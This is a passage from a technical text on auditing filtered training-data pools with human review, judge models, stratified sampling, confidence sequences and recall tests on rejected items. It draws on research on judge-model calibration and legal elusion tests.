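| Adjustment with the best λ | about 1,380 |
| Flagged and unflagged strata, proportional allocation | about 1,380 |
| Flagged and unflagged strata, Neyman allocation | about 780 |

Even a rough version of this allocation keeps most of the benefit. Giving flagged revisions anywhere from 10% to 50% of the reviews saves at least a third of the labels. If they get more than about 70%, the estimate is less precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size.

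The weak point is the unflagged group, which contains 300 of the 1,000 bad revisions. About 578 of the 780 reviews are of unflagged revisions, and reviewers find fewer than two bad ones among them on average. In 16% of audits they find none, and the estimate for the whole pool drops to about 0.7%. The auditor should therefore calculate an exact bound for each group, as with the *SynthAVE* labels.

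The judge is even more useful when the auditor only needs to find out whether there are any bad revisions. Reading 23 flagged revisions gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one, while sampling from the whole pool takes 299 reviews to reach the same chance. But if those 23 are all good, the auditor has learned nothing about the revisions that the judge passed.

### When the scores are too confident

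Many judges and filters give a score instead of a yes or no, and the auditor can form strata from the scores. The scores don't have to be accurate, because the human verdicts within each stratum determine the estimate.

Choi and colleagues tested this using models' stated confidence in their own answers. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and the researchers simulated 5,000 audits of its answers, each with 200 human labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every confidence group got the same number of labels, 2.46 when labels were proportional to the number of answers in each group, and 2.41 under ideal Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did badly because most answers were in the high-confidence groups, which got too few labels.

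The ideal allocation gained little there, compared with 48% in the example. A fifth of the answers were wrong, so outcomes varied a good deal even at high confidence. Unequal sampling can gain much more in the example pool, where outcomes vary six times as much among flagged revisions as among the rest.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the effects of sampling and adjustment separately on real human judgements. They used three sets of human preferences between model answers, and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. In the main tests, they grouped items into ten strata by automatic score and revealed a quarter of the human labels, allocated in proportion to each stratum's size. Grouping by score helped in every reported comparison, and for one question-answering system the squared error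 was almost three times as high without it. After this grouping, even the best linear adjustment reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5.3%, because the strata had already used most of the information in the scores.

Unequal allocation was riskier. The researchers used the scores to predict in which strata human verdicts would vary most, and gave those strata more labels. This lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one. In that system's top stratum, the scores were close to 1, which implied that nearly every answer had proper support, but people found support for only 77%. The allocation rule had cut the stratum from 25 labels to 5, so people reviewed very few answers from a group that contained many errors.

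This mistake is especially likely in an accepted pool because every revision in it has already scored well with the filter. Suppose the auditor in the example trusted the judge too much and expected only 3 in 100,000 unflagged revisions to be bad, instead of about 320. Neyman's formula would then allocate 78% of the reviews to flagged revisions, and the audit would need 36% more reviews than a simple random sample.

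Making the scores less extreme before allocating labels reduced the squared error in 20 of 27 tests, and making them more extreme increased it in 26. Liu, Zou and colleagues also tried learning the allocation from a pilot. Averaging the learned allocation with the score-based one gave a lower error than using scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but the usual 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata, which needs no pilot and can't leave a large group with too few labels. For rare errors, it is worth adding a moderate extra share of labels for flagged revisions.

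### The dispute over corrections

Statisticians disagree about which correction to apply to a judge's marks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favour the Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works when the share of bad items changes between calibration and use, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

In the example, suppose an auditor calibrates the judge on the pool with 1% bad revisions and reuses those labels for a new pool with 3%. The judge flags 6.95% of the new pool. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct rate, 3%. Prediction-powered inference gives 2.3% with λ = 1 and 1.2% with the tuned λ = 0.12, so the tuned version would miss almost all of the increase.

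Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) emphasise precision instead in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that when the human labels are a random sample of the items under study, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is as precise as any method can be in large samples.

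They also compared the methods on pairs of model answers, with human votes known for 10% of the pairs. The 90% intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for the original prediction-powered method and 0.27 to 0.30 for the tuned one. Under the normal approximation, the 40 to 50 human votes alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so even the tuned method showed no visible gain over ignoring the judge.

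The two camps largely agree on how much human review a judge model can save. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge has equal error rates on good and bad items and is right less than 85% of the time, their method cannot beat human review, whatever the share of bad items. If 1% of the items are bad, the judge must be right about 99% of the time. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare model answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

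Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with one shared calibration estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with an interval from 49 to 19 points less. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

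Much smaller changes would mislead an auditor when errors are rare. If the judge's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 6% on a new pool that still had 1% bad revisions, the old calibration would give a corrected rate of 2.5%. The auditor couldn't distinguish this from a real increase in bad revisions without new human labels.

Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each model before trusting any correction. With a poor judge, the tuned method is safer than the Rogan-Gladen correction. As J approaches zero, λ does too, so the tuned estimate relies increasingly on the human labels, while the Rogan-Gladen weight, 1/J, grows without limit.

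A third approach is to accept some bias in return for less variance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict those error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower in a version with strata. The gains were largest when there were few labels. However, a biased estimate makes it harder for an audit to guarantee an upper bound on the failure rate.

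If the auditor is checking a single accepted pool and draws the human sample at random from it, Rogan-Gladen loses its main advantage, and the tuned adjustment or strata are more precise. Reusing old labels saves work only if the judge's error rates haven't changed, and checking that takes new labels.

### Why a judge like the filter helps least

All the savings depend on how well the judge recognises bad revisions that the filter missed. In the example with 120,000 revisions before filtering, a judge that was an exact copy of the filter would catch 90% of the bad ones, but it would catch none in the accepted pool because it passes every revision there.

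A different model can have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Suppose the filter and the judge each miss 10% of all bad revisions, and φ is the correlation between their misses. The judge then misses a share of 0.1 + 0.9φ of the bad revisions that the filter let through. The next table shows how this affects the saving from ideal Neyman allocation, with the judge's false-alarm rate in the accepted pool fixed at 5%.

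| Correlation between misses | Share of accepted bad revisions the judge catches | Saving in human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 73% |
| 0.39 | 55% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 16% |

The two non-zero correlations come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured how often nine models from seven developers made mistakes on the same items. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used for revisions of one prompt, nine votes with that correlation are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes, similar to the 2.6 for *SynthAVE*'s panel of 21.

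When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing a judge from another developer barely helped, because errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

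Part of the correlation could come from ambiguous items, where the majority answer may not be the only reasonable one. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.7. The models are no longer current and the task is much simpler than judging a long revision, so the right value of φ for a particular filter and judge is unknown, and an auditor can estimate it only from human labels.

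Some of these limits may not apply to stronger judges. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no method of correcting a judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. But a developer with a judge that is clearly better than the filter would probably do more good by using that judge as the filter.

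### Calibrating on accepted revisions

Developers often have human labels from building the filter and may want to use them to calibrate the judge for the audit. Those labels usually cover unfiltered revisions, on which the judge's error rates can differ greatly from those on the accepted pool, because the filter removes the revisions that are easiest to recognise as bad, along with good ones that look suspicious.

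Suppose the judge in the example behaves as follows.

| | Accepted by the filter | Rejected by the filter | All revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad revisions that the judge flags | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 8,550 of 9,000 (95%) | 92.5% |
| Good revisions that the judge flags | 4,950 of 99,000 (5%) | 3,300 of 11,000 (30%) | 7.5% |

An auditor who calibrated on all revisions would use the rates in the last column. In the accepted pool, where the judge flags 5.65%, the Rogan-Gladen correction would then give a bad-revision rate of (0.0565 − 0.075)/(0.925 − 0.075), or −2.2%. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 and the same labels gives −0.6%. Software that replaces negative rates with zero would report no bad revisions in a pool that contains 1,000. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows for a change in the share of bad items, but it fails here because the judge's error rates have changed.

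Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose testing a calibration on every new population before relying on it, by labeling a small sample and checking whether the calibrated scores are right on average. They tried this on answers to 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 in place of human reviewers. A calibration learned from one system's answers remained valid for three others but failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, where the scores were off by 0.31 on average.

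A small sample is enough to detect an error that large. But in an accepted pool where 1% of revisions are bad, an error of half a percentage point would matter too. Measuring the average error that precisely takes about 1,400 labels, almost as many as the 1,500 direct reviews the judge was supposed to replace.

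## May an audit stop early, or be repeated after the filter is repaired?

An audit can take days, so auditors are tempted to check the result as they go and stop once it looks good. Suppose the tolerable bad rate is 3%, and a pool passes if the exact 95% upper bound on its bad rate is no higher than that. If 3% of the pool is bad and the auditor checks once, at a sample size fixed in advance, the pool passes at most 5% of the time. The table shows the effect of checking after every 50 reviews and stopping at the first pass.

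| Reviews so far | Bad revisions allowed | Chance of passing at this check alone | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | cannot pass | – | – |
| 100 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 150 | 0 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 1 | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| 250 | 2 | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 350 | 5 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 400 | 6 | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| 450 | 7 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| 500 | 8 | 3.5% | 11.1% |

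Each check has at most a 5% risk of passing the bad pool, but the pool can pass at any of nine checks, so the total risk is more than twice the stated 5%. An auditor who ignores the bound and stops when the observed rate is 1% or less will pass the bad pool about 30% of the time, mostly because 22% of first batches of 50 contain no bad revisions.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this habit to the 1940s and quotes a 1954 name for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". It also cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

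An audit may stop early if the auditor plans the early checks in advance and makes each one stricter than a single check would be. For example, the auditor could check after 150 reviews and then every 50 up to 400, allowing no bad revisions at the first check and raising the limit by one at each later check. A pool with 3% bad revisions then passes 4.7% of the time across all the checks. A pool with 1% passes 83% of the time, after an average of about 270 reviews. A single sample of 350 with at most five bad revisions gives similar protection and passes the 1% pool 86% of the time, but always takes 350 reviews.

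Stopping early to fail a dataset never raises the risk of passing a bad one. Under the plan that requires 390 reviews and allows at most seven bad revisions, the auditor can stop and fail the dataset at the eighth bad revision.

### Intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each review, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. The auditor can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and report the current interval.

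The usual construction imagines a gambler. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, explain that if someone repeatedly bets against a candidate rate and makes a lot of money, the candidate can be ruled out. Suppose the gambler starts with €1 and bets that the rate is 1%, against the claim that it is 3%. Each good revision multiplies the money by 0.99/0.97, and each bad one by 0.01/0.03. If the rate really is 3%, the average multiplier is

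0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (0.01/0.03) = 1,

so the game is fair and the gambler has €1 on average however long it lasts. At most one gambler in 20 can then ever reach €20, because otherwise the average would exceed €1. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds over the whole game and not just at one chosen moment. The auditor can rule out 3% as soon as the money reaches €20, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

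The bet takes 147 clean reviews to rule out a 3% rate of bad revisions, and each bad revision adds about 54. A fixed sample needs only 99 clean reviews. The gambler could also finish in 99 by staking everything on each revision being good, but would then lose all the money at the first bad one. The extra 48 reviews allow the audit to continue after a bad revision. The bet uses the inverse of the likelihood ratio in Wald's sequential test and omits that test's rule for failing a dataset.

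To get an interval, the gambler plays a separate game against every possible rate, and the interval contains the rates against which the money is still below €20. If the gambler divides the first €1 evenly among all alternatives, the interval has a simple form. After x bad revisions in n reviews, it contains every rate m for which

P(exactly x bad in n reviews, if the rate is m) > 0.05/(n + 1).

For three bad revisions in 300, this gives 0.03% to 4.9%, which is about 1.8 times as wide as the exact interval at a fixed sample size, 0.2% to 2.9%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar widening for a more general method, whose intervals stay within twice the ordinary width as the sample grows 100,000-fold. Yes-or-no verdicts require little computation. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal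 Gambling Strategies* (2022) gives a betting scheme that needs the same small amount of computation after every item.

Part of the extra width comes from keeping the intervals valid however long sampling continues, but no auditor needs to continue forever. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) narrows the intervals by fixing the earliest and latest sample sizes in advance. One version resembles Pocock's design for medical trials and is narrower through most of that range. Another resembles the O'Brien-Fleming design, which makes it harder to stop early and easier to stop near the end. Both rely on large-sample approximations, which are poor when an audit has found only a few bad revisions. Exact calculation, as for the plan with checks from 150 to 400, is safer in that case.

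### How election audits use them

Election officials in some places check a reported result by drawing paper ballots at random. In *RiLACS*, Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) show how to run such a check with a confidence sequence. A vote for the reported winner counts as 1, a vote for the loser as 0 and an invalid ballot as ½. The reported winner really won if the average over all ballots is above ½. Officials draw ballots one at a time, update the lower limit for the average, and confirm the result once that limit passes ½. If it never does, they count every ballot.

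This limits the risk of confirming a wrong result. If the reported winner actually lost, the true average is ½ or less, so officials can confirm the result only if the interval misses the true average. With a 95% confidence sequence, that happens at most 5% of the time.

Such audits can need only a small sample when the margin is wide. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) calculated that if the reported margins in the 2016 US presidential election were right, sampling 1% of ballots with a 5% risk limit would have confirmed the outcome with at least 99% probability in 42 states.

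A dataset audit can use the same procedure, with "the rate is below 3%" in place of "Alice won". Election officials can settle an unclear result by counting every ballot, and *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) suggests setting a maximum sample size after which they do this. Few developers can read a whole pool, however, so a dataset has to fail if its result is still unclear at the maximum sample size.

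### A combination with judge models

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with scores from several judge models. Items arrive one at a time, and every judge model scores each one. A program uses the labels collected so far to estimate how much human verdicts vary among similar items, and gives the new item a higher chance of human review where they vary more. Every item keeps some minimum chance of review. The program weights each human label by the inverse of its item's chance of review, adjusts the result with the judge models' scores, and tests every candidate value of the average by betting against it.

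The guarantee comes from the random selection, so bad judges make the intervals wider but don't invalidate them. In simulations with 10,000 items and three judges, the intervals contained the true value throughout in more than 95% of 500 runs. This held even when the researchers biased the judges, made their errors highly correlated, or gave them all the same blind spot on 8% of the items.

The simulations also tested simpler ways to choose which items people read. Choosing items on which the judges disagreed was markedly worse than choosing at random, and choosing items on which the judges were undecided was about as good as random. The learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels than random choice.

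Gao and colleagues then ran the method on three real datasets, with GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judges. The table shows how many human labels were needed for an interval 10 percentage points wide. The last column gives the size of a simple random sample that has the same width under the normal approximation, if the auditor fixes the size in advance and uses no judges.

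| Dataset and quantity | True value | Gao and colleagues | Best rival method | Fixed random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena: how often a model's choice matches a person's | 0.62 | 870 | 1,100 | about 360 |
| AllSides: average political leaning of news articles, from 0 (left) to 1 (right) | 0.52 | 483 | 566 | at most 384 |
| Misinfo: share of headlines that are misinformation | 0.55 | 616 | 742 | about 380 |

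The method needed 15% to 21% fewer labels than the best rival that also allows stopping at any time. But stopping early is of little use to an auditor who only wants an interval of a certain width, because the necessary sample size is predictable for values near one half. In the simulations, the final interval was 5.4 points wide when it had to be valid at every moment, and 3.4 points wide when the researchers calculated it once at the end. Early stopping is more useful in a pass-or-fail audit, where a very good pool can pass early.

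None of these tests resembles a well-filtered pool, because all the true values lie between 0.5 and 0.62. An interval 10 points wide is useless for a rate near 1%. The researchers also drew every stream from a fixed collection and treated the human labels as correct, but in a real sequence of batches the bad-acceptance rate can change and reviewers make mistakes.

### After the filter is repaired

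When a dataset fails an audit, developers usually study the bad revisions, repair the filter and audit again. They can't use the same sample for the second audit. Suppose reviewers find 12 bad revisions in a sample of 390 from a pool of 100,000, of which 3,000 are bad. The developers add rules that reject those 12. On the old sample, the repaired filter leaves 378 revisions, all good, which would give an upper bound of 0.8% on the rate of bad revisions. But if every bad revision has a different fault, the rules remove only those 12, and the pool still contains 2,988 bad revisions, or about 3%.

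After a filter is repaired, auditors can use the old sample to check that the repair catches the errors that prompted it. To measure the new error rate, they need a fresh random sample of the data the repaired filter accepts.

Drawing a fresh sample for each audit doesn't remove the problem of repeated attempts. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes the same loop in the use of software that helps lawyers find relevant documents. The lawyers sample the unread documents, and if the sample contains too many relevant ones, they use it to train the software further and sample again. The loop is more likely to end when a sample happens to contain a smaller share of relevant documents than the unread documents as a whole.

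If each audit has a 5% risk of passing a bad dataset, all five versions are bad and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

If each audit has a 10% risk of passing a bad filter, the risk that at least one of five audits does so is 41%. The risk is lower if the repairs work, since some versions will then be good. But a developer whose repairs do nothing, or who draws another sample from the same pool after each failure, faces the full risk.

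The developer should divide the 5% risk among the attempts before making the first one. A developer who will make at most five attempts can give each a risk of 1%, or can give the first 2.5% and halve the risk each time, which keeps the total below 5% however many attempts follow. The table shows how many clean reviews each attempt then needs to support a limit of 1%. Without any correction, each attempt needs 299.

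| Attempt | Equal shares of the risk | Halving the risk each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 368 |
| 2 | 459 | 437 |
| 3 | 459 | 505 |
| 4 | 459 | 574 |
| 5 | 459 | 643 |

Halving requires fewer reviews for a developer who expects to pass within two attempts. Each further attempt adds about 69 reviews, which is modest given that the number of attempts is unlimited.

Developers should also compare every version with the same tolerable rate, not with the previous version. If each new filter may be up to half a percentage point worse than the last, five approvals can take the rate from 1% to 3.5%. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied this gradual decline, which drug regulators call bio-creep. In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules, including one that tested each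 update against the current version at a fixed error level. Rules that limited the total risk across the series of updates controlled it without blocking many useful updates. Those rules test each update only on data collected after its developers proposed it.

### False patterns among the errors

A repair usually targets a pattern, such as a topic or an answer length that seems to produce most of the errors. When there are few errors and many possible patterns, some patterns will appear by chance. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated properties, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will look significant 64% of the time.

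Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how misleading such patterns can be. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading long texts, then searched part of the questions for properties associated with errors and held back the rest. Of 34 properties, 20 showed a difference in error rates of at least 10 percentage points. Only one of the 20 passed an ordinary significance test, and it failed after a correction for testing 34 properties. In the questions they searched, the model's error rate was 36 points lower on those with a high density of names and similar phrases, but in the held-back questions the difference was 5 points.

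Their own procedure compares the real properties with shuffled copies, which show how large a difference chance can produce, and then tests the properties that pass this comparison on the held-back questions. It found the difficulty built into an artificial task, where the error rate was 65% for questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% for the others. But it is no better than standard corrections. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern existed, it still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs with the LongBench data, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

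Small samples also miss real patterns. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, the procedure confirmed a true difference of 10 points less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time. An audit with 12 bad revisions in 390 is unlikely to do much better, so the errors may be unevenly distributed even if the audit confirms no pattern.

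An auditor who suspects that revisions with a certain property are often bad can check by reading fresh revisions with that property. If 10% of them are bad, 29 reviews have a 95% chance of including at least one, so finding none is strong evidence against the pattern. Repantis and colleagues warn against using the held-back errors to adjust the patterns or thresholds, because those errors would no longer be an independent check. Auditors don't need statistics for faults with an obvious cause, such as the empty test outputs in *X-Coder*.

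### When an old audit stops applying

An audit result applies only to one fixed pool of data, judged by one written standard. It remains accurate for that pool and standard, but may no longer apply to the data the developer wants to use.

**A new revising model or new prompts** can change how many bad revisions reach the filter, and therefore the bad-acceptance rate. A new model may also make errors that the filter is worse at catching. The pool of revisions produced after either change therefore needs its own sample.

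If the developer raises the filter's score threshold, the members of the old sample that still pass are a random sample of the smaller pool. The auditor can recalculate the rate from them, unless the developer used the auditor's verdicts on the old sample to choose the new threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the old sample still represents the revisions that had already passed, so the auditor needs to sample only the newly admitted revisions, as a separate stratum.

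If the standard changes, the old verdicts no longer count, even for the same pool. But the old sample is still random, so reviewers can judge it again under the new standard, unless the developer adjusted the standard to suit the revisions in that sample.

Dividing the allowed risk of error among a series of audits doesn't solve the problem of changing data. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that existing methods for controlling errors over repeated approvals work only if the data's distribution stays the same.

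### What earlier audits can contribute

A Bayesian auditor can use earlier results as a prior, a starting belief about the rate of bad revisions that the new sample updates. Suppose earlier audits found 5 bad revisions in 1,000. If the auditor gives those reviews the same weight as new ones, about 50 new reviews that find no bad revisions give a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. With no earlier data and every rate equally likely at the start, the auditor needs 298 such reviews.

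The saving depends on the new pool being like the old ones, which is what the audit is supposed to test. If something has broken and the rate is now 3%, a sample of 50 will still be clean 22% of the time, while a sample of 298 will almost never be clean. Giving the old reviews less weight is safer but removes most of the benefit. If each counts as a tenth of a new one, the auditor still needs about 290 clean reviews.

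Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017), in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, designed a Bayesian audit of database records that starts by treating every possible number of errors as equally likely. They chose this assumption because, they argued, a single faulty procedure could corrupt any number of records. For a database of 300 records, the auditor can claim a 95% probability that fewer than 5% are wrong after checking 50 records with no errors, 77 with one or 101 with two.

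Bayesian probabilities don't need a correction for planned early checks if the prior expresses what the auditor really believed, as Ramdas and colleagues note, but convenient default priors can cause problems. A 95% probability doesn't limit the risk of a false claim to 5%. Spencer and Kevan de Lopez put the chance of wrongly making the 5% claim at less than 10% for an audit with several possible stopping points and at most 103 records.

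Factories instead use past results to decide how strict the next inspection is. Under the international sampling standard ISO 2859-1, an inspector moves to a stricter plan when two of five or fewer consecutive deliveries fail, and returns to the normal plan after five in a row pass. Deliveries that a supplier has repaired and resubmitted don't count towards the switch. If five deliveries fail under the stricter plan, inspection stops until the supplier improves the process. After a long run of good results, the inspector may take smaller samples.

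These rules suit a long series of pools from one stable process. A developer who changes the revising model every few months may never have five comparable pools. The rules also take effect late. If the rate rises from 1% to 2%, each pool has only about a 50% chance of failing the 390-review plan, so it takes about four pools on average to get two failures. By then, the developer may have trained on the two that passed.

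## Must the audit also sample what the filter rejected?

A developer whose dataset fails an audit will often tighten the filter, which usually discards more good revisions. An audit of the accepted pool can't show how many. In the example, the filter rejected 20,000 of 120,000 revisions, and 11,000 of the rejected revisions were good. The accepted pool would have been the same if all 20,000 had been good, or if none had.

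### Why accepted revisions can't answer the question

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, turn this observation into a theorem. They study any process that selects some items from a large collection, such as a search for documents relevant to a lawsuit. The auditor wants an upper bound on the number of relevant items left out, and the bound must be correct at least 95% of the time, no matter which items are relevant. They prove that if the auditor reads only selected items, the bound can't be lower than the size of the whole excluded pool.

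The proof compares two collections with the same selected items. In the second, every excluded item is relevant. An auditor who reads only selected items sees the same evidence in both collections and so gives the same bounds. A correct bound for the second collection has to cover the whole excluded pool, so the auditor must give a bound that large at least 95% of the time. The same is then true for the first collection, even if none of its excluded items are relevant.

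For revisions, "relevant" means "good". An auditor who read all 100,000 accepted revisions and found 99,000 good ones would know only that the filter kept between 83% and 100% of the good revisions. The lower figure is 99,000 of 119,000, which assumes that all 20,000 rejected revisions were good. The range is wider for filters that reject a larger share. *From Procedures to Permissions* kept 2,871 of 4,413 records, so even if all the kept records were good, its filter could have kept anywhere between 65% and 100% of the good ones.

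The theorem holds however the filter works. An auditor who assumes that quality changes smoothly with the filter's score could extrapolate from revisions just above the threshold to those just below it. This assumption may be reasonable, but testing it requires reading rejected revisions.

### How many rejected revisions to read

Suppose the auditor wants to show that fewer than m of the N₀ rejected revisions are good. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that if none of them are good, the audit must still read, on average, at least

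(1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

rejected revisions. Here δ is the risk of a false all-clear, and β is the risk of giving no all-clear when no good revisions were rejected.

To see why, suppose that m good revisions are scattered at random among the N₀ rejected ones, and that the auditor reads T of the N₀. The chance that the auditor reads any of the good ones is at most mT/N₀. If T is much smaller than N₀/m, the auditor will probably see only bad revisions and give a false all-clear. This holds even if the auditor uses earlier verdicts to choose each revision and also reads every accepted revision.

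With 20,000 rejected revisions, m = 200 and both risks at 5%, any method needs at least 90 reviews. A simple random sample needs about 300, so a more efficient method could reduce the number of reviews by at most about two-thirds.

That calculation suits a filter that rejects almost no good revisions. If a filter rejects many, a small sample is enough to show it. In the example, a sample of 100 rejected revisions would include about 55 good ones. This gives an exact interval of 44.7% to 65.0%, or roughly 8,900 to 13,000 good revisions in the rejected pool.

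### The share of good revisions kept

The share of good revisions that the filter keeps is called recall in research on search systems. It is

good accepted / (good accepted + good rejected).

Suppose the auditor also reads 300 accepted revisions and finds three bad ones. The estimated recall is then 99,000/(99,000 + 11,000), or 90%. For a lower bound, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine the lowest plausible number of good accepted revisions with the highest plausible number of good rejected ones. With the 5% risk split equally between the two numbers, the bound is 97,100/(97,100 + 13,000), or 88.2%.

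The two samples together fill in the whole two-by-two table, so they also give an estimate that the filter let through 10% of the bad revisions. This estimate is far less precise because it depends on just three bad revisions in the accepted sample. Combining the two exact intervals gives a range of about 2% to 29%.

Recall is harder to establish when relevant items are rare. In the paper's worked example, a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. The auditor reads 300 of the excluded sentences and finds none relevant, so the search missed at most 853 relevant sentences. The auditor also reads 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, which implies at least 4,983 in the selected pool. Recall is then at least 85%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have lowered that bound to 79%, and two would have lowered it to 75%.

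The guarantees hold only if the developer finalizes the filter before anyone sees the verdicts. Wrongly rejected revisions will suggest ways to loosen the filter, but loosening it, like any repair, requires fresh samples.

A developer can keep some freedom in choosing the score threshold by listing several in advance, along with the largest acceptable loss of good revisions. The auditor tests the most lenient threshold first, then stricter ones in order until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed. Each test can use the full 5% risk of error because a stricter threshold never loses fewer good revisions. The procedure can choose a threshold that loses too many good revisions only if the first such threshold passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

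### An audit of 600 exclusions

*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) studied a type of bug in the software that prepares AI models to run on particular hardware, and audited what its language-model filter had excluded. Two separate model reviews sorted 7,509 public bug reports and security records, and a third settled disagreements. The filter passed 780 on for closer study and excluded 6,729.

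The researchers froze the filter's decisions and drew 600 exclusions at random. Two people judged each one independently, without seeing the models' decisions. The standard required at least 95% of all exclusions to be correct. Based on an exact hypergeometric calculation, the filter would pass if the sample contained at most 21 wrongly excluded reports. A filter with 5% of its exclusions wrong would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with 3% wrong would pass about 81% of the time.

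The reviewers agreed on 592 of the 600 records before discussion. After discussion, they concluded that the filter had wrongly excluded four reports, so 99.3% of the sampled exclusions were correct. Applied to all the excluded records, this error rate implies that the filter missed about 45 reports, with an exact confidence interval of 14 to 111.

The filter's recall was less impressive. People eventually confirmed 264 relevant reports among the 780, so Li and colleagues estimate it at 264/309, or 85%, with an interval of 70% to 95%. The pass limit was too generous to protect recall. The filter would still have passed with 21 wrongly excluded reports in the sample, even though it would then have missed about 236 relevant reports and found 264. Relevant reports were so rare that a filter that excluded all 7,509 records would have been correct about 96% of the time.

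Li and colleagues didn't publish the list of sampled records or the individual verdicts. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic but not the judgements.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have sampled rejected documents for years. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents that the other side is entitled to see, and software helps find them among millions. The documents the search leaves out are called the null set, and the share of them that is relevant is called elusion. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc.* (2018), the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the null set. The defendants offered only to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing.

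You can infer little about recall from a low elusion rate alone. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, point out that if 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion rate of 1%.

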